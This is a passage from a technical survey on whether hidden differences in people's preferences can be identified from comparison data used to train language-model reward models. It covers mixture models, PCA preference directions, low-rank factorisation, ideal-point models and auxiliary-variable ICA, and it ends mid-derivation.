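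Repeating a comparison cannot distinguish people who waver between two real preferences from people who toss a coin, because both groups contradict themselves 42% of the time. Adding an "abstain" button can distinguish them, because the share of people who press it is α. But abstention data alone cannot distinguish the waverers from the firmly divided population, because nobody in either group abstains. An analyst needs both kinds of data to determine μ, τ and α together.

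These methods can require a lot of data. Saravanan and colleagues consider a rule for when to ask a better question (α is above a threshold), personalise (only τ is above its threshold) or average out the noise (neither is). By their formula, if the true values are at least 0.1 from the thresholds, guaranteeing the right decision on one comparison with 95% probability takes about 61,000 anonymous choices, 15,000 repeated pairs and 960 answers with an abstain option. This is a worst-case bound, and their simulations needed far less data. With 512 anonymous choices per comparison and at most 64 of each of the other kinds, the combined data reliably led to the right decision, while anonymous choices alone did little better than guessing. The simulations used only synthetic data that matched the theory's assumptions.

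Real people may not match these assumptions. Someone who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it for consistency, which would make wavering preferences look firm and inflate τ. How stable people's answers are in practice has to be measured. People without a preference may favour whichever answer comes first, and then even μ mixes preference with habit. A reliable τ also doesn't distinguish lasting differences in what people value from lasting differences in how they read the instructions.

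### Patterns across many comparisons

Saravanan and colleagues do not restrict how a person's answers to different comparisons relate to each other. If every user follows the Bradley–Terry model with fixed weights on known features, the pattern of results across comparisons contains more information than any single result.

For example, Ana scores the short direct answer 2, the long cautious one 1 and the long direct one 0. In the population with 60% on Ana's side and 40% opposed, 54.6% choose short direct over long cautious, and 54.6% choose long cautious over long direct. If one set of Bradley–Terry scores described the whole population, these two shares would imply that 59.2% choose short direct over long direct. The actual share is 57.6%. An analyst who assumes that each person follows the Bradley–Terry model could conclude from the mismatch that people differ. But the population with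 80% indifferent people has the same mismatch, so the analyst still couldn't tell how they differ.

Gautier and Kitamura (2012), in *Nonparametric Estimation in Random Coefficients Binary Choice Models*, show precisely what binary choices leave out, in a broader class of models that includes this one. Let f(β) be the density of people with weights β, and split it into two parts:

odd part = [f(β) − f(−β)] / 2

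even part = [f(β) + f(−β)] / 2

The choice shares depend only on the odd part. They can show by how much the people with one set of tastes outnumber those with the opposite set, but not how many people are in either group. A split of 60% to 40% therefore produces the same choice shares as 20% holding one set of tastes and nobody holding the opposite set.

This ambiguity disappears if all the users' weights lie on one side of some plane through zero, which means no two users can be exact opposites. One weight with the same sign for everyone is enough. In economics, price often has such a weight, because almost nobody prefers to pay more, and a shared dislike of spelling mistakes might work similarly for written answers. Suppose everyone gives spelling mistakes a weight of −1. In one population, half the people have a brevity weight of 2 and half have −2, and in another nobody cares about length.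 Both populations split evenly between short and long answers of equal quality, and in both 27% choose an answer with mistakes over an otherwise identical clean one. But 39% of the divided population choose a short answer with mistakes over a long clean one, compared with 27% of the other population, because most of the people who prefer brevity accept the mistakes.

A preference that everyone shares can reveal one on which people differ, provided that the data include trade-offs between the two. However, the proof requires features that vary continuously and without limit, so a label such as "short" or a word count with a maximum would not qualify.

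Another way to restrict the possibilities is to assume that there are only a few types of user. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, study populations with exactly two Bradley–Terry types, each with its own score for every item. They prove that anonymous comparisons among at least five items almost always determine both sets of scores and the size of each type. Counting equations makes this threshold plausible. Five items give ten pairs, and so ten observable shares, for nine unknowns: four free scores per type and the proportion of people in one type. Four items give only six shares for seven unknowns. The proof of the base case uses computer algebra to check that, for one particular choice of scores, the equations have a unique solution apart from swapping the types. It then uses a theorem from algebraic geometry to extend this result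 to almost all other choices.

"Almost all" excludes a set of measure zero, so randomly drawn scores have zero probability of falling in it. Exact opposites belong to that set. Nearly opposite types do not, but by continuity their choice shares are close to those of exact opposites, so telling the two cases apart would take a great many comparisons. The theorem also requires an accurate share for each of the ten pairs, so many people must judge the same five answers. It covers only two types, so an analyst must already know that there isn't a third.

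### A third option

Chidambaram and colleagues recommend a different remedy, which is to offer people three answers instead of two. Suppose half of a population has a brevity weight of 2 and half has −2, and each person picks one of three answers: short (brevity 1), medium (0) or long (−1). The people who like brevity pick short 87% of the time, medium 12% and long 2%. The others do the reverse. Over the whole population, 44% pick short, 12% pick medium and 44% pick long. Indifferent people would pick each answer a third of the time, so the low share for medium shows that the population is divided.

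The model behind this example extends Bradley–Terry to any number of options. If ψ(y) lists the features of answer y, then

P(choose y₁) = average over users of exp(β·ψ(y₁)) / Σᵢ exp(β·ψ(yᵢ))

where β·ψ(y) is the user's score for y. Economists call this the random-coefficients logit, or mixed logit, and have used it for decades.

A short calculation shows why three options differ from two. Start with options that a user scores equally, so that each has probability p, and raise the score of one by a small amount u. Its probability changes by approximately

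p(1 − p)u + ½ p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)u²

The u² term is zero with two options (p = ½) and u²/27 with three (p = ⅓). Users with weights β and −β have the same u², so the term does not cancel when we average over them. It measures how strong people's tastes are, regardless of direction.

Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, prove that a single choice per person can identify the entire distribution. Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem for language models, with four conditions:

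1. *There are at least three options.* This requires a change in how developers collect data, but a person needs to name only a favourite, not a full ranking.
2. *The distribution of β does not have extremely heavy tails.* The technical version, the Carleman condition, ensures that the averages of β, β², β³ and so on determine the distribution. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all satisfy it. It concerns the people rather than the data, and no finite sample could confirm it.
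3. *The features of each option vary in every direction around a common point.* This is milder than the unlimited range that Gautier and Kitamura need, since small variations are enough. But the features have to vary continuously and separately. If the cautious answers in a dataset are always the long ones, the condition fails.
4. *Users' tastes are independent of the features they see.* Random assignment of prompts and answers achieves this. Logs from a public chatbot would probably violate it, because anxious users ask different questions from confident ones.

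The theorem also assumes that the features ψ are known, and this premise matters more for finding hidden dimensions than any of the four. An analyst who has already measured brevity and caution can learn how people's weights on them vary. But if the analyst also has to discover the features, guardedness and bluntness could describe the same users, and a third option would not settle which description is right.

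The theorem also requires many different triples of answers. With one fixed list of answers and no features linking it to others, longer rankings are necessary. *MoPLEx* (Li and Wang, 2026) notes that a mixture of k types can become unidentifiable when k exceeds half the number of ranked answers, so ranking three answers may not separate even two types. On two preference datasets, its method of grouping annotators by full rankings improved clustering accuracy by an average of 43.7% over baselines that used either a single type or a mixture fitted to pairs.

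### Several choices from each person

If comparisons are not anonymous, binary choices can be enough to identify a person's weights. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that a person's choice probabilities determine their weights if the comparisons differ in enough independent ways. Ana's log-odds of choosing a short answer over an equally cautious long one are 2, and her log-odds of choosing a cautious answer over an equally long direct one are 1, so her weights are 2 for brevity and 1 for caution. An analyst needs at least as many independent comparisons as there are features, and enough choices from Ana to estimate the probabilities accurately. Language models represent text with very long lists of features, so Chidambaram and colleagues regard this approach as impractical for realistic reward models. Principal component analysis could shorten the list, but it finds response factors, which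 need not be user factors.

There is a useful case between having one choice per person and having enough choices to solve for each person's weights. Suppose the population is split evenly between Ana's weights and their opposite, and each person makes two choices that are linked as coming from the same person: short direct against long cautious, and short cautious against long direct. People with Ana's weights tend to pick the short answer both times, and people with the opposite weights tend to pick the long one both times, so 71% of people choose the same length twice. If everyone were indifferent, the figure would be 50%. Two linked choices per person can therefore show that the population is divided, even though they provide little information about any individual.

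*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the compatible conclusion that even minimal information about users improves the result of training chatbots on mixed preferences. Full feedback from every type of user makes it possible to learn the best behaviour. The paper also proves that methods which train directly on preferences cannot both learn this behaviour reliably and use data efficiently.

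### A test with planted personalities

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the value of a third option on artificial users whose types they knew. Their method, EM-DPO, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's score depends on how much likelier the answer is under the trained model than under the original one. EM-DPO trains several copies of a language model, one for each presumed type of user, and alternates between two steps:

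1. For each user, estimate the probability of belonging to each type, from the type's estimated size and how well its model predicts that user's choices.
2. Re-estimate the size of each type from these probabilities, and retrain each model on all the choices, giving more weight to users who probably belong to its type.

Each artificial user made a single choice, picking whichever of two or three phrases best matched their personality. The phrases came from a set of 990, such as "act wild and crazy", and each scored −1, 0 or +1 on one of five personality traits. The researchers defined three personalities for these users. The first was open, outgoing and emotionally stable, with weights of 3 on openness, 2 on extraversion and −2.5 on neuroticism. The second had the opposite weights. The third had weights of 2 on conscientiousness and 2 on agreeableness.

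To score the result, the researchers took the model that best suited each personality and measured how often it favoured the phrase that such users preferred. The last column averages these accuracies in proportion to the size of each group:

| Training | Open and outgoing (30%) | Exact opposite (30%) | Conscientious and agreeable (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models trained on the true types | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.710 | 0.744 |
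| EM-DPO, choices among three | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.634 | 0.604 |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 0.515 | 0.550 | 0.651 | 0.580 |
| One shared model | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.666 | 0.580 |

The results for binary choices match the theory's prediction. The preferences of the two groups with opposite personalities cancel out, so the pooled data look as if they came from 40% conscientious and agreeable people and 60% indifferent ones. The shared model therefore does best on the conscientious group and is close to guessing on the other two. With binary choices, EM-DPO does no better on average than the shared model.

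Choices among three options help the two opposed groups, as expected, but only a little. They close about 15% of the gap between the shared model and the models trained on true types, and accuracy on the conscientious group falls. The gains for the two opposed groups, seven and three percentage points, are also uncertain. If each accuracy comes from the 256 evaluation examples listed in the researchers' settings, its standard error is about three points.

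Recovery can be poor even when the distribution is identifiable in theory, partly because the signal is hard to detect in finite data. The u²/27 term means that a taste strong enough to move a score by half a point changes a three-way choice probability by less than one percentage point beyond the part that cancels. A single choice also gives little information about which type a user belongs to, so each model trains on a mixture of all the types.

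The fitting procedure is another weak point. If all the copies start identical, every user is equally likely to belong to each type, so the copies all receive the same training and never separate. The researchers therefore started from a rough clustering of users and ran the procedure for five rounds. They acknowledge that the result is sensitive to the starting point and that the procedure can stall before reaching the best solution. The separate models trained on the true types show that the language model can represent these personalities, although those models also had the advantage of much labelled data.

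The experiment does not satisfy the theorem's conditions. The trait scores are limited to −1, 0 and +1 instead of varying continuously, and EM-DPO sees only the text of the phrases, not their scores on the five traits. The test is therefore better evidence about EM-DPO under hard conditions than about the theorem.

In a second test, the researchers simulated users from four countries' opinion polls and gave each user 32 questions, so each user's choices were linked. EM-DPO reached a country-weighted accuracy of 0.742, close to the 0.748 of models trained on the true countries. But one shared model reached 0.739, so the countries differed too little for any method to find much.

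### Opposed subgroups in one reward model

*Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, examines the shared model's failure on opposed personalities. It simulates two subgroups with opposite preferences over five attributes and fits one Bradley–Terry model to their pooled choices. The fitted weights are close to zero. The model predicts the pooled choices well, with a mean squared error of 0.008, but its error within each subgroup is 0.06 to 0.07. Its predicted probabilities are typically off by about 9 percentage points for the population and about 25 for a member of either subgroup. In a further simulation, the ratio of within-group error to pooled error rose from 1.08 to 4.32 as the subgroups grew more different.

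As with the four users' pooled comparisons, the shared model describes nobody in the population. This happens because it uses one set of weights, and a model with two types might avoid the problem. The paper also argues that when subgroups conflict, no amount of pooled data can identify both their sizes and their preferences. This is true when the subgroups have exactly opposite preferences, but it is too strong as a general claim, given the proof that two Bradley–Terry types are almost always identifiable from comparisons among five or more items.

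The paper proposes that research on serving diverse users should disclose four things:

- the make-up of the subgroups in the data
- the estimated preferences within each subgroup, with their uncertainty
- the size of the identification gap, meaning how much the data leave undetermined
- how far the conclusions depend on prior assumptions about the mixture of subgroups

Anonymous data leave the make-up of the subgroups open, so researchers may be unable to report it. They can still vary their prior assumptions and see what changes. Suppose an analyst starts out believing that a 60–40 split over brevity and caution is three times as likely as a population in which 20% side with Ana and 80% are indifferent. No number of anonymous comparisons will change that ratio.

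## What do linear factor methods determine about preferences?

Anonymous comparisons contain little information about how people differ, but two recent methods extract "preference directions" from them. Both use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Luo and colleagues developed the approach for language models and called it Decomposed Reward Models. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to simulated robots and cars and calls its method P3L.

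Both turn each response into an embedding, a vector of numbers that summarises it, and apply PCA to the differences between chosen and rejected embeddings. They keep both directions of each axis, because PCA does not determine which end people prefer. A new user's comparisons then set the weights on these directions.

### What the labels contribute

People's choices have surprisingly little influence on the axes. Let Δ be the first response's embedding minus the second's, and let y be +1 if the person chose the first response and −1 if they chose the second. The chosen-minus-rejected vector is then yΔ. PCA works from the average of these vectors multiplied by their own transposes, and

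(yΔ)(yΔ)ᵀ = y²ΔΔᵀ = ΔΔᵀ

because y² is always 1. The label has disappeared. If we flipped every choice in the dataset at random, this average would stay exactly the same.

Labels can still enter through the mean. Standard PCA first centres the data by subtracting the mean vector m, the average of yΔ, so the covariance matrix is

C = average of ΔΔᵀ − mmᵀ

The choices therefore add information to the axes only through m, a single direction that shows how chosen answers differ from rejected ones on average.

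Suppose the two answers in each pair differ by 3 units of length and 1 unit of caution, with all four combinations of signs equally common. Here is what centred PCA would find in three populations:

| How people choose | Mean m (length, caution) | Variance along length | Variance along caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random | (0, 0) | 9 | 1 |
| Half always choose the cautious answer, half the direct one | (0, 0) | 9 | 1 |
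| Everyone always chooses the cautious answer | (0, 1) | 9 | 0 |

Length is the first axis in all three populations, although nobody in them cares about it. A population divided over caution looks the same as one choosing at random. When everyone agrees on caution, centring removes that shared preference. The axes describe how the answers vary, with some of the population's shared preferences removed.

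Luo and colleagues motivate PCA with an argument about the usual training objective for a reward model. For a direction w and small scores, the average log-probability of the observed choices is approximately

−log 2 + ½ wᵀm − ⅛ wᵀSw

where S is the average of ΔΔᵀ. Only the middle term depends on the labels. Luo and colleagues assume that m is zero, which deletes that term. The remaining expression is highest for the direction of *least* variance, whereas PCA puts the direction of most variance first. Their derivation misses this because it leaves the sign of a constant unspecified. The constant is −¼, and with that value their final equation has no solution except w = 0. They do describe the link between PCA and preference learning as approximate, but this argument does not support even an approximate link.

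The two methods may differ in whether they centre the data. Luo and colleagues used the Python library scikit-learn's default PCA, which subtracts the mean. Kalra and colleagues don't mention centring in their description of P3L. Without centring, the labels would have no effect on the axes for a given embedding.

That last condition matters because an embedding can carry information from earlier choices. In their main experiments, Luo and colleagues took embeddings from two reward models. Training on preferences tends to move the embeddings of two answers apart when the answers differ in ways annotators cared about, so those differences may account for more of the variance. PCA can then find directions relevant to preferences without using the new labels. But these reward models learned from pooled choices, so they are a poor source of information about disagreement.

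P3L has two versions, and in one of them people's choices shape the embeddings before PCA is applied. The anonymous version trains the embedding network without using choices. The network learns to place two partly masked copies of the same movement sequence close together and a different sequence further away. The other version uses annotator identities, so the network learns to place sequences chosen by the same annotator close together and those chosen by another annotator further away.

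### What the tests measured

Luo and colleagues tested their directions on benchmark categories such as humour and scientific rigour. For each category, five labelled examples set the weights on 100 directions (50 axes, each in both senses). They compared the result with a single trained direction, which received no such examples, and with sets of random directions, which did. These are the average accuracies, using the better of two kinds of random direction where they tried both:

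| Source of the embeddings | One trained direction | Random directions | PCA directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B reward model | 0.714 | 0.848 | 0.900 |
| Llama3-8B reward model | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.931 |
| Gemma-2-9B chat model | 0.746 | 0.630 | 0.796 |

PCA directions did best in every row, so they are a useful set of building blocks. But with the Gemma reward model, random directions achieved almost three quarters of the improvement. Much of the benefit there came from having many directions and a few examples for choosing among them.

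The individual directions are harder to interpret than their best scores suggest. The direction that scored 96% on humour was the best of 100 directions compared on the same test examples, and each category had only a little over 80 examples. That direction also tied for best on user-friendliness, and another was best on both storytelling and linguistic creativity. The experiment tested the directions on benchmark categories rather than on individual people, so it could not show that people differ along them.

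Kalra and colleagues did have users, although artificial ones. Each wanted exactly one thing, such as driving fast or opening a microwave. The researchers collected between 15 and 250 comparisons from each new user, depending on the task, and then predicted further choices:

| Task and number of user types | One shared reward model | P3L, anonymous | P3L, with identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving, 3 | 70.2% | 78.7% | 84.9% |
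| Reaching with a robot arm, 4 | 54.7% | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| Humanoid movement, 5 | 76.3% | 77.9% | 88.3% |
| Kitchen tasks, 4 | 55.3% | 72.2% | 78.4% |

The anonymous version could have succeeded even if its axes did not depend on people's choices. A robot arm moves in a limited number of ways, so the main axes of its movement are likely to be useful for describing where someone wants it to go. P3L used two axes for this task. Counting both directions along each axis gives four directions, which matches the number of goals. A new user's comparisons then show which direction that user prefers. Shuffling the training labels and repeating the PCA would test this explanation directly.

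Identities made a larger difference when the researchers trained robots on the learned rewards. In the kitchen with four tasks, robots trained with the anonymous version completed the task the user wanted 5% of the time, and those trained with the version that included identities did so 66% of the time.

### Linking each user's choices

Other methods keep track of who made each choice from the start. LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, and PReF, introduced by Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, are both low-rank reward models, which give each user a set of weights on shared scoring functions. In the notation of Eldagla and colleagues, user u's score for response y to prompt x is

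r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

Here e(x, y) is the embedding. Each of the K columns of the matrix V turns an embedding into one score, and the K numbers in w_u are this user's weights on those scores. The Bradley–Terry model converts differences in r_u into choice probabilities.

In the LoRe experiments, the embedding comes from a fixed reward model, and training adjusts V and all the users' weights together. Each user's weights are nonnegative and sum to one. For a new user, LoRe keeps V fixed and learns only that user's weights, so a few comparisons can be enough.

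PReF allows negative weights and trains a neural network to produce the shared scores. It arranges the choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. A singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA, gives a first approximation of the table as user weights multiplied by shared scores. Training then improves both the weights and the scores. For a new user, PReF picks each question to reduce uncertainty about that user's weights. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

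The table is only useful if different users judge the same pairs. PRISM, a dataset of about 1,500 people's feedback on chatbots, has no such overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues added synthetic judgements, giving 50 for each prompt.

### Brevity and warmth, or their sum and difference

The earlier switch from brevity and caution to guardedness and bluntness is possible in any model of this form, because the formula for r_u contains a product of two unknowns, V and w_u. Take any invertible K × K matrix R, replace V with VR, and replace every user's w with R⁻¹w. Then

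(VR)(R⁻¹w) = V(RR⁻¹)w = Vw

and every score stays the same.

For example, suppose two users, Eva and Finn, judge answers by their brevity and warmth. Eva's weights are 3 for brevity and 1 for warmth, and Finn's are 1 and −1. Let R have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The new scoring functions are brevity plus warmth and brevity minus warmth. Eva's weights become 2 and 1, and Finn's become 0 and 1.

| Answer | Brevity, warmth | Sum, difference | Eva's score | Finn's score |
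|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and cool | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Long and warm | 0, 1 | 1, −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Short and warm | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 4 | 0 |

Both pairs of columns give the same scores. Eva's score for the short, cool answer is 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 in the original description and 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 in the new one. Both descriptions give her an 88% chance of choosing it over the long, warm answer. But Finn has two tastes in one description and only one in the other, so even the number of things a person cares about depends on the choice of R.

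Linear factor methods also don't determine how similar users' weights are. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two users' weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For Eva and Finn it is 0.45. If we double the warmth scores and halve everyone's weight on warmth, no prediction changes, but the cosine rises to 0.81. An analyst who groups users by their weights could therefore get different groups from models that make the same predictions. Comparing users by the scores they give to actual answers avoids this problem.

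This is the rotation problem in factor analysis, which psychologists use to explain test results by a few underlying abilities. A model with verbal and numerical ability can fit exactly as well as one with general ability and a contrast between verbal and numerical ability. In preference data, users correspond to the pupils and comparisons to the tests.

Shenfeld and colleagues recognise that their factorisation is not unique. This caused a practical problem during training, when either the weights or the shared scores tended to become very large. They made training more stable by adding a penalty on the length of each user's weight vector. The penalty does not rule out rotated versions of the factorisation, because rotating a vector does not change its length.

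Eldagla and colleagues instead split each user's weights into a population average and a personal deviation, w_u = w̄ + δ_u. They interpret only the products Vw̄ and V(w̄ + δ_u), which describe the scoring functions of the population and of each user and are the same for every R. They don't interpret the columns of V because those change with R.

### What stays fixed

As with Ana, enough varied comparisons determine Eva's whole scoring function up to an added constant. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Fan, Kwon and Zhu, 2025) fixes that constant by convention, setting each user's average score over all items to zero.

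If the users are varied enough, their scoring functions also determine the space that the columns of V span. Eva's and Finn's weights point in different directions, so they determine the plane of brevity and warmth. If Finn's weights were 6 and 2, twice Eva's, the two users would determine only a line. The model could include or omit any other direction without affecting their choices. In general, determining the span of K shared functions requires K users with linearly independent weights.

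Users can differ along fewer dimensions than there are functions. If each user's weights sum to one, as in LoRe, a higher weight on one function leaves less for the others, so users can differ along at most K − 1 dimensions when there are K functions. With two functions, for example, one weight determines the other, so users can differ along only one dimension.

Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, works out how varied users need to be for a system to choose the best response for each of them. Kang measures success by regret, the score a user loses by getting a response other than their favourite. Kang proves that a simple learner's total regret stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs, if the users' weights cover every hidden direction that could change somebody's favourite response. If they do not, every learner in a broad class has a worst case in which total regret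 grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. The proof assumes a finite set of users, each of whom prefers their favourite by at least a fixed margin.

A stronger condition is easier to check. Let G be the average of wwᵀ over users. If a response's hidden features change by a vector g, a user's score changes by w·g, and the average squared change across users is gᵀGg. The condition requires gᵀGg to be positive for every nonzero g, so that every possible change in the features affects at least one user's score. It would fail if Finn's weights were 6 and 2, because raising brevity by 1 and lowering warmth by 3 would leave both users' scores unchanged. With Finn's actual weights of 1 and −1, the same change would raise his score by 4.

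Kang tested the result in a simulation with ten users and ten hidden dimensions. Over 400,000 rounds, regret accumulated early and then levelled off, as the theorem predicts. The simulated users met the diversity condition, so the experiment did not test what happens when that condition fails.

Kang calls user diversity the driver of "personalized identifiability", but diversity identifies each user's best response rather than the dimensions behind it. A varied population stays varied when w is replaced with R⁻¹w. Eva and Finn meet the diversity condition whether we describe them by brevity and warmth or by the sum and difference of the two, so diversity gives no reason to prefer either description.

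### Rules for choosing axes

To identify individual dimensions, an analyst has to add a rule that selects one R. Several rules do this, but each depends on an assumption about people.

One way to choose the axes is singular value decomposition, which requires perpendicular scoring functions and uncorrelated user weights, and orders the axes by how much they contribute to differences in scores. The axes are unique, apart from their signs, if no two contribute equally. But people's tastes may be correlated, and the method only returns axes with uncorrelated weights. Suppose brevity and warmth are perpendicular functions of equal size, and people's weights on them have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The method then selects their sum and difference, with variances of 1.5 and 0.5. Any other nonzero correlation between −1 and 1 gives the same two axes, and a correlation of zero leaves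 every rotation equally good, so the method never singles out brevity and warmth in this example.

This helps explain an encouraging result for PReF. Shenfeld and colleagues used a language model to simulate 84 users, each with two traits drawn from seven attributes, such as preferring short or long answers. They then gave GPT-4 the highest- and lowest-scoring responses on each learned axis and asked it to label the axis. Some labels, including "Informal vs. Formal", closely resembled the assigned attributes. But the 84 users cover every combination of two traits equally, so their tastes are uncorrelated by design. A singular value decomposition should find the attributes if they also vary separately across the responses, and by different amounts, but real users' tastes may be correlated.

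Varimax, a standard rule in factor analysis, chooses the rotation that maximises the variance of the squared weights, which favours factors with a few large weights and many close to zero. It suits a population in which most people are indifferent to most things and a few care a great deal. If tastes are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, all rotations score equally well, as in linear ICA.

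Varimax can also select the wrong axes with confidence. Suppose four equally large groups have these weights on brevity and warmth:

| Group | Brevity, warmth | After a 45-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Likes both | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 |
| Likes brevity, dislikes warmth | 1, −1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Dislikes brevity, likes warmth | −1, 1 | 0, −1.41 |
| Dislikes both | −1, −1 | −1.41, 0 |

In the original description, every squared weight is 1, so the variance is zero. After the rotation, half the squared weights on each factor are 2 and half are 0, which gives a variance of 1. Varimax therefore selects the rotated axes, even though everyone in this population has separate tastes for brevity and warmth.

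The same table shows the risk of assuming that each user cares about only one factor. If this assumption holds and every factor has at least one such user, the axes are unique up to order and scale, because each user's scoring function points along one of them. In the table, the data fit the assumption perfectly on the rotated axes, even though it is false of the users. Few people care about only one quality of an answer, though the artificial users in the P3L experiments did. Sparse methods relax the assumption by allowing each user a few factors.

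LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. Geometrically, this makes the shared functions the corners of a shape that contains every user, which is a line segment for two functions and a triangle for three. This excludes many choices of R, but usually not all. Suppose there are two functions, A and B, and every user's weight on A lies between 0.2 and 0.8. We could move the corners inwards to 0.8A + 0.2B and 0.2A + 0.8B, and every user would still lie between them. We could also move them outwards, since a longer segment would still contain every user.

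The corners become unique if we also assume that there is a user at each one. We can then find them by looking for the most extreme users. In one simulation, Bose and colleagues nearly met this condition by creating users who each followed almost exactly one of ten reward models. But LoRe's training does not require a user at each corner, and the experiment measured how well the model predicted choices rather than whether it recovered the ten reward models.

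Even if the corners were unique, each would describe a whole type of user, such as someone who wants short, accurate and correctly spelled answers, rather than a dimension in the usual sense. If everyone dislikes spelling mistakes, that dislike is part of every corner, because each user's weights on the corners sum to one. A user may also be far from the centre only because their choices are consistent. Doubling all of Eva's preference weights would move her further from the centre and make her choices more predictable, but her tastes would stay in the same proportions.

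The number of corners does not equal the number of dimensions either. When Eldagla and colleagues also tried LoRe on their artificial users with conflicting tastes, it needed separate functions for the two ends of a single dimension. LoRe was right 51% of the time with one shared function, because non-negative weights cannot represent people who dislike what others like. It reached 88.8% with two functions, about the same as the 89.0% that their own method achieved with one function and weights of either sign.

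*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* also uses non-negative weights that sum to one. It describes each shared function as scoring a distinct preference style, such as conciseness or formality, but the constraint on the weights does not guarantee that each function scores a distinct style.

### Ideal points

All these models assume that if some brevity is good, more is better. A single weight on length can't describe someone who wants about 150 words and dislikes both 50 and 500. The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed an alternative, the ideal-point model, in which each person has a favourite location in a space of options and prefers whatever is closer to it. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to responses from AI models. It learns a function f that places responses in a space where distance reflects preference, and represents each user's ideal point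 as a mixture of K shared prototypes.

Distances leave less ambiguity than weighted sums. If a user's ideal point in the learned space is a, the choice between responses 1 and 2 depends on

‖f₂ − a‖² − ‖f₁ − a‖² = ‖f₂‖² − ‖f₁‖² − 2a·(f₂ − f₁)

The last term is a weighted sum like those in LoRe and PReF, with a as the weights. If it were the only term, we could stretch one axis of the space and shrink that coordinate of every ideal point to compensate. But stretching the axis also changes ‖f₂‖² − ‖f₁‖², which is the same for all users, so moving their ideal points cannot correct this change. If users and responses vary enough, and we know how differences in distance translate into probabilities, we can only rotate, reflect or shift the whole space without changing the predictions. PAL does not assume that we know this translation, so the overall scale is also undetermined.

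So an ideal-point model can determine how far apart two users are relative to other pairs of users, which a weighted-sum model cannot do from its weights alone. But the ideal-point model does not determine the axes, because rotating a space of brevity and warmth by 45 degrees changes neither the distances nor anyone's choices. PAL's prototypes have the same problem as LoRe's corners, since PAL also mixes its prototypes with non-negative weights that sum to one.

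A second version of PAL lets the prototypes depend on the prompt, so the same person can want caution in a medical answer and directness in a programming one. It replaces distance with the angle between a response's vector and the user's. Like distances, these angles stay the same under any rotation of the space. Bose and colleagues point out that this version is a special case of their own formula.

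Chen and colleagues tested PAL on artificial users, each with one of two to six possible interests, such as art or mathematics. Given enough comparisons, accuracy approached 100% as the number of prototypes reached the true number of interests. On real judgements of text summaries, PAL predicted 59.3% of choices with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict instructions to annotators about what counts as a good answer suppress disagreement in such data. In the training data of Pick-a-Pic, a collection of preferences between AI-generated images, more than one user judged 12,487 of the pairs, and users disagreed on only 701 of these.

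## Which side information makes hidden factors identifiable?

Choices alone don't determine the axes of a preference model, and every rule for picking axes requires an assumption about people's tastes. Other information about users can narrow the options. An auxiliary variable is an observed quantity, such as a user's country, that changes the distribution of the hidden factors. Requiring the factors to be independent within every country leaves fewer possible sets of factors than requiring independence only in the population as a whole.

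Suppose people's tastes for brevity and warmth are independent and normally distributed. In one country both have a variance of 1, so rotating the axes by any angle gives two new factors that are also independent. In a second country, brevity has a variance of 4 and warmth still has a variance of 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees there gives factors with a correlation of 0.6, so we can reject them in favor of brevity and warmth, the only pair that is independent in both countries.

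The second country would not help if its people differed only in liking brevity more on average. Its cloud would be as round as the first but centered elsewhere, so every rotation would still fit the data from both countries.

### The auxiliary-variable theorem

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) extends this idea to nonlinear mixtures. Its model has n hidden factors z, observed data x and an auxiliary variable u, and it makes three main assumptions.

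1. *The factors are independent given u.* They can be dependent overall, provided that u accounts for the dependence. Each factor's distribution also has the form

   p(zᵢ | u) = [Qᵢ(zᵢ) / Zᵢ(u)] × exp(Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u))

The k functions Tᵢⱼ determine which features of the distribution u can change, and the numbers λᵢⱼ(u) control how u changes them. A normal factor whose mean and variance both depend on u has k = 2, with the functions z and z². Qᵢ does not depend on u, and Zᵢ makes the probabilities add up to one.

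2. *The mixing is the same for every u.* The data are x = f(z) + noise. The function f can be very complicated, but it must never send two different sets of factors to the same point.

3. *The auxiliary variable takes at least nk + 1 values that affect the factors differently enough.* Choose one value, u₀, as a reference, and subtract its λs from those of nk other values. The resulting nk lists of differences must be linearly independent, so that no list is a combination of the others.

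The proof first shows that two models which agree with the noise included also agree without it. With as many observed variables as factors, the log-density of the noise-free data is

log p(x | u) = log |det J(x)| + Σᵢ log Qᵢ(zᵢ) − Σᵢ log Zᵢ(u) + Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u)

where z = f⁻¹(x) and J contains the derivatives of f⁻¹. The first term measures how much the unmixing stretches or squeezes space near x. It is the troublesome one, because an unknown f can give it almost any shape. But it does not depend on u, so we can remove it by subtracting the same equation at u₀:

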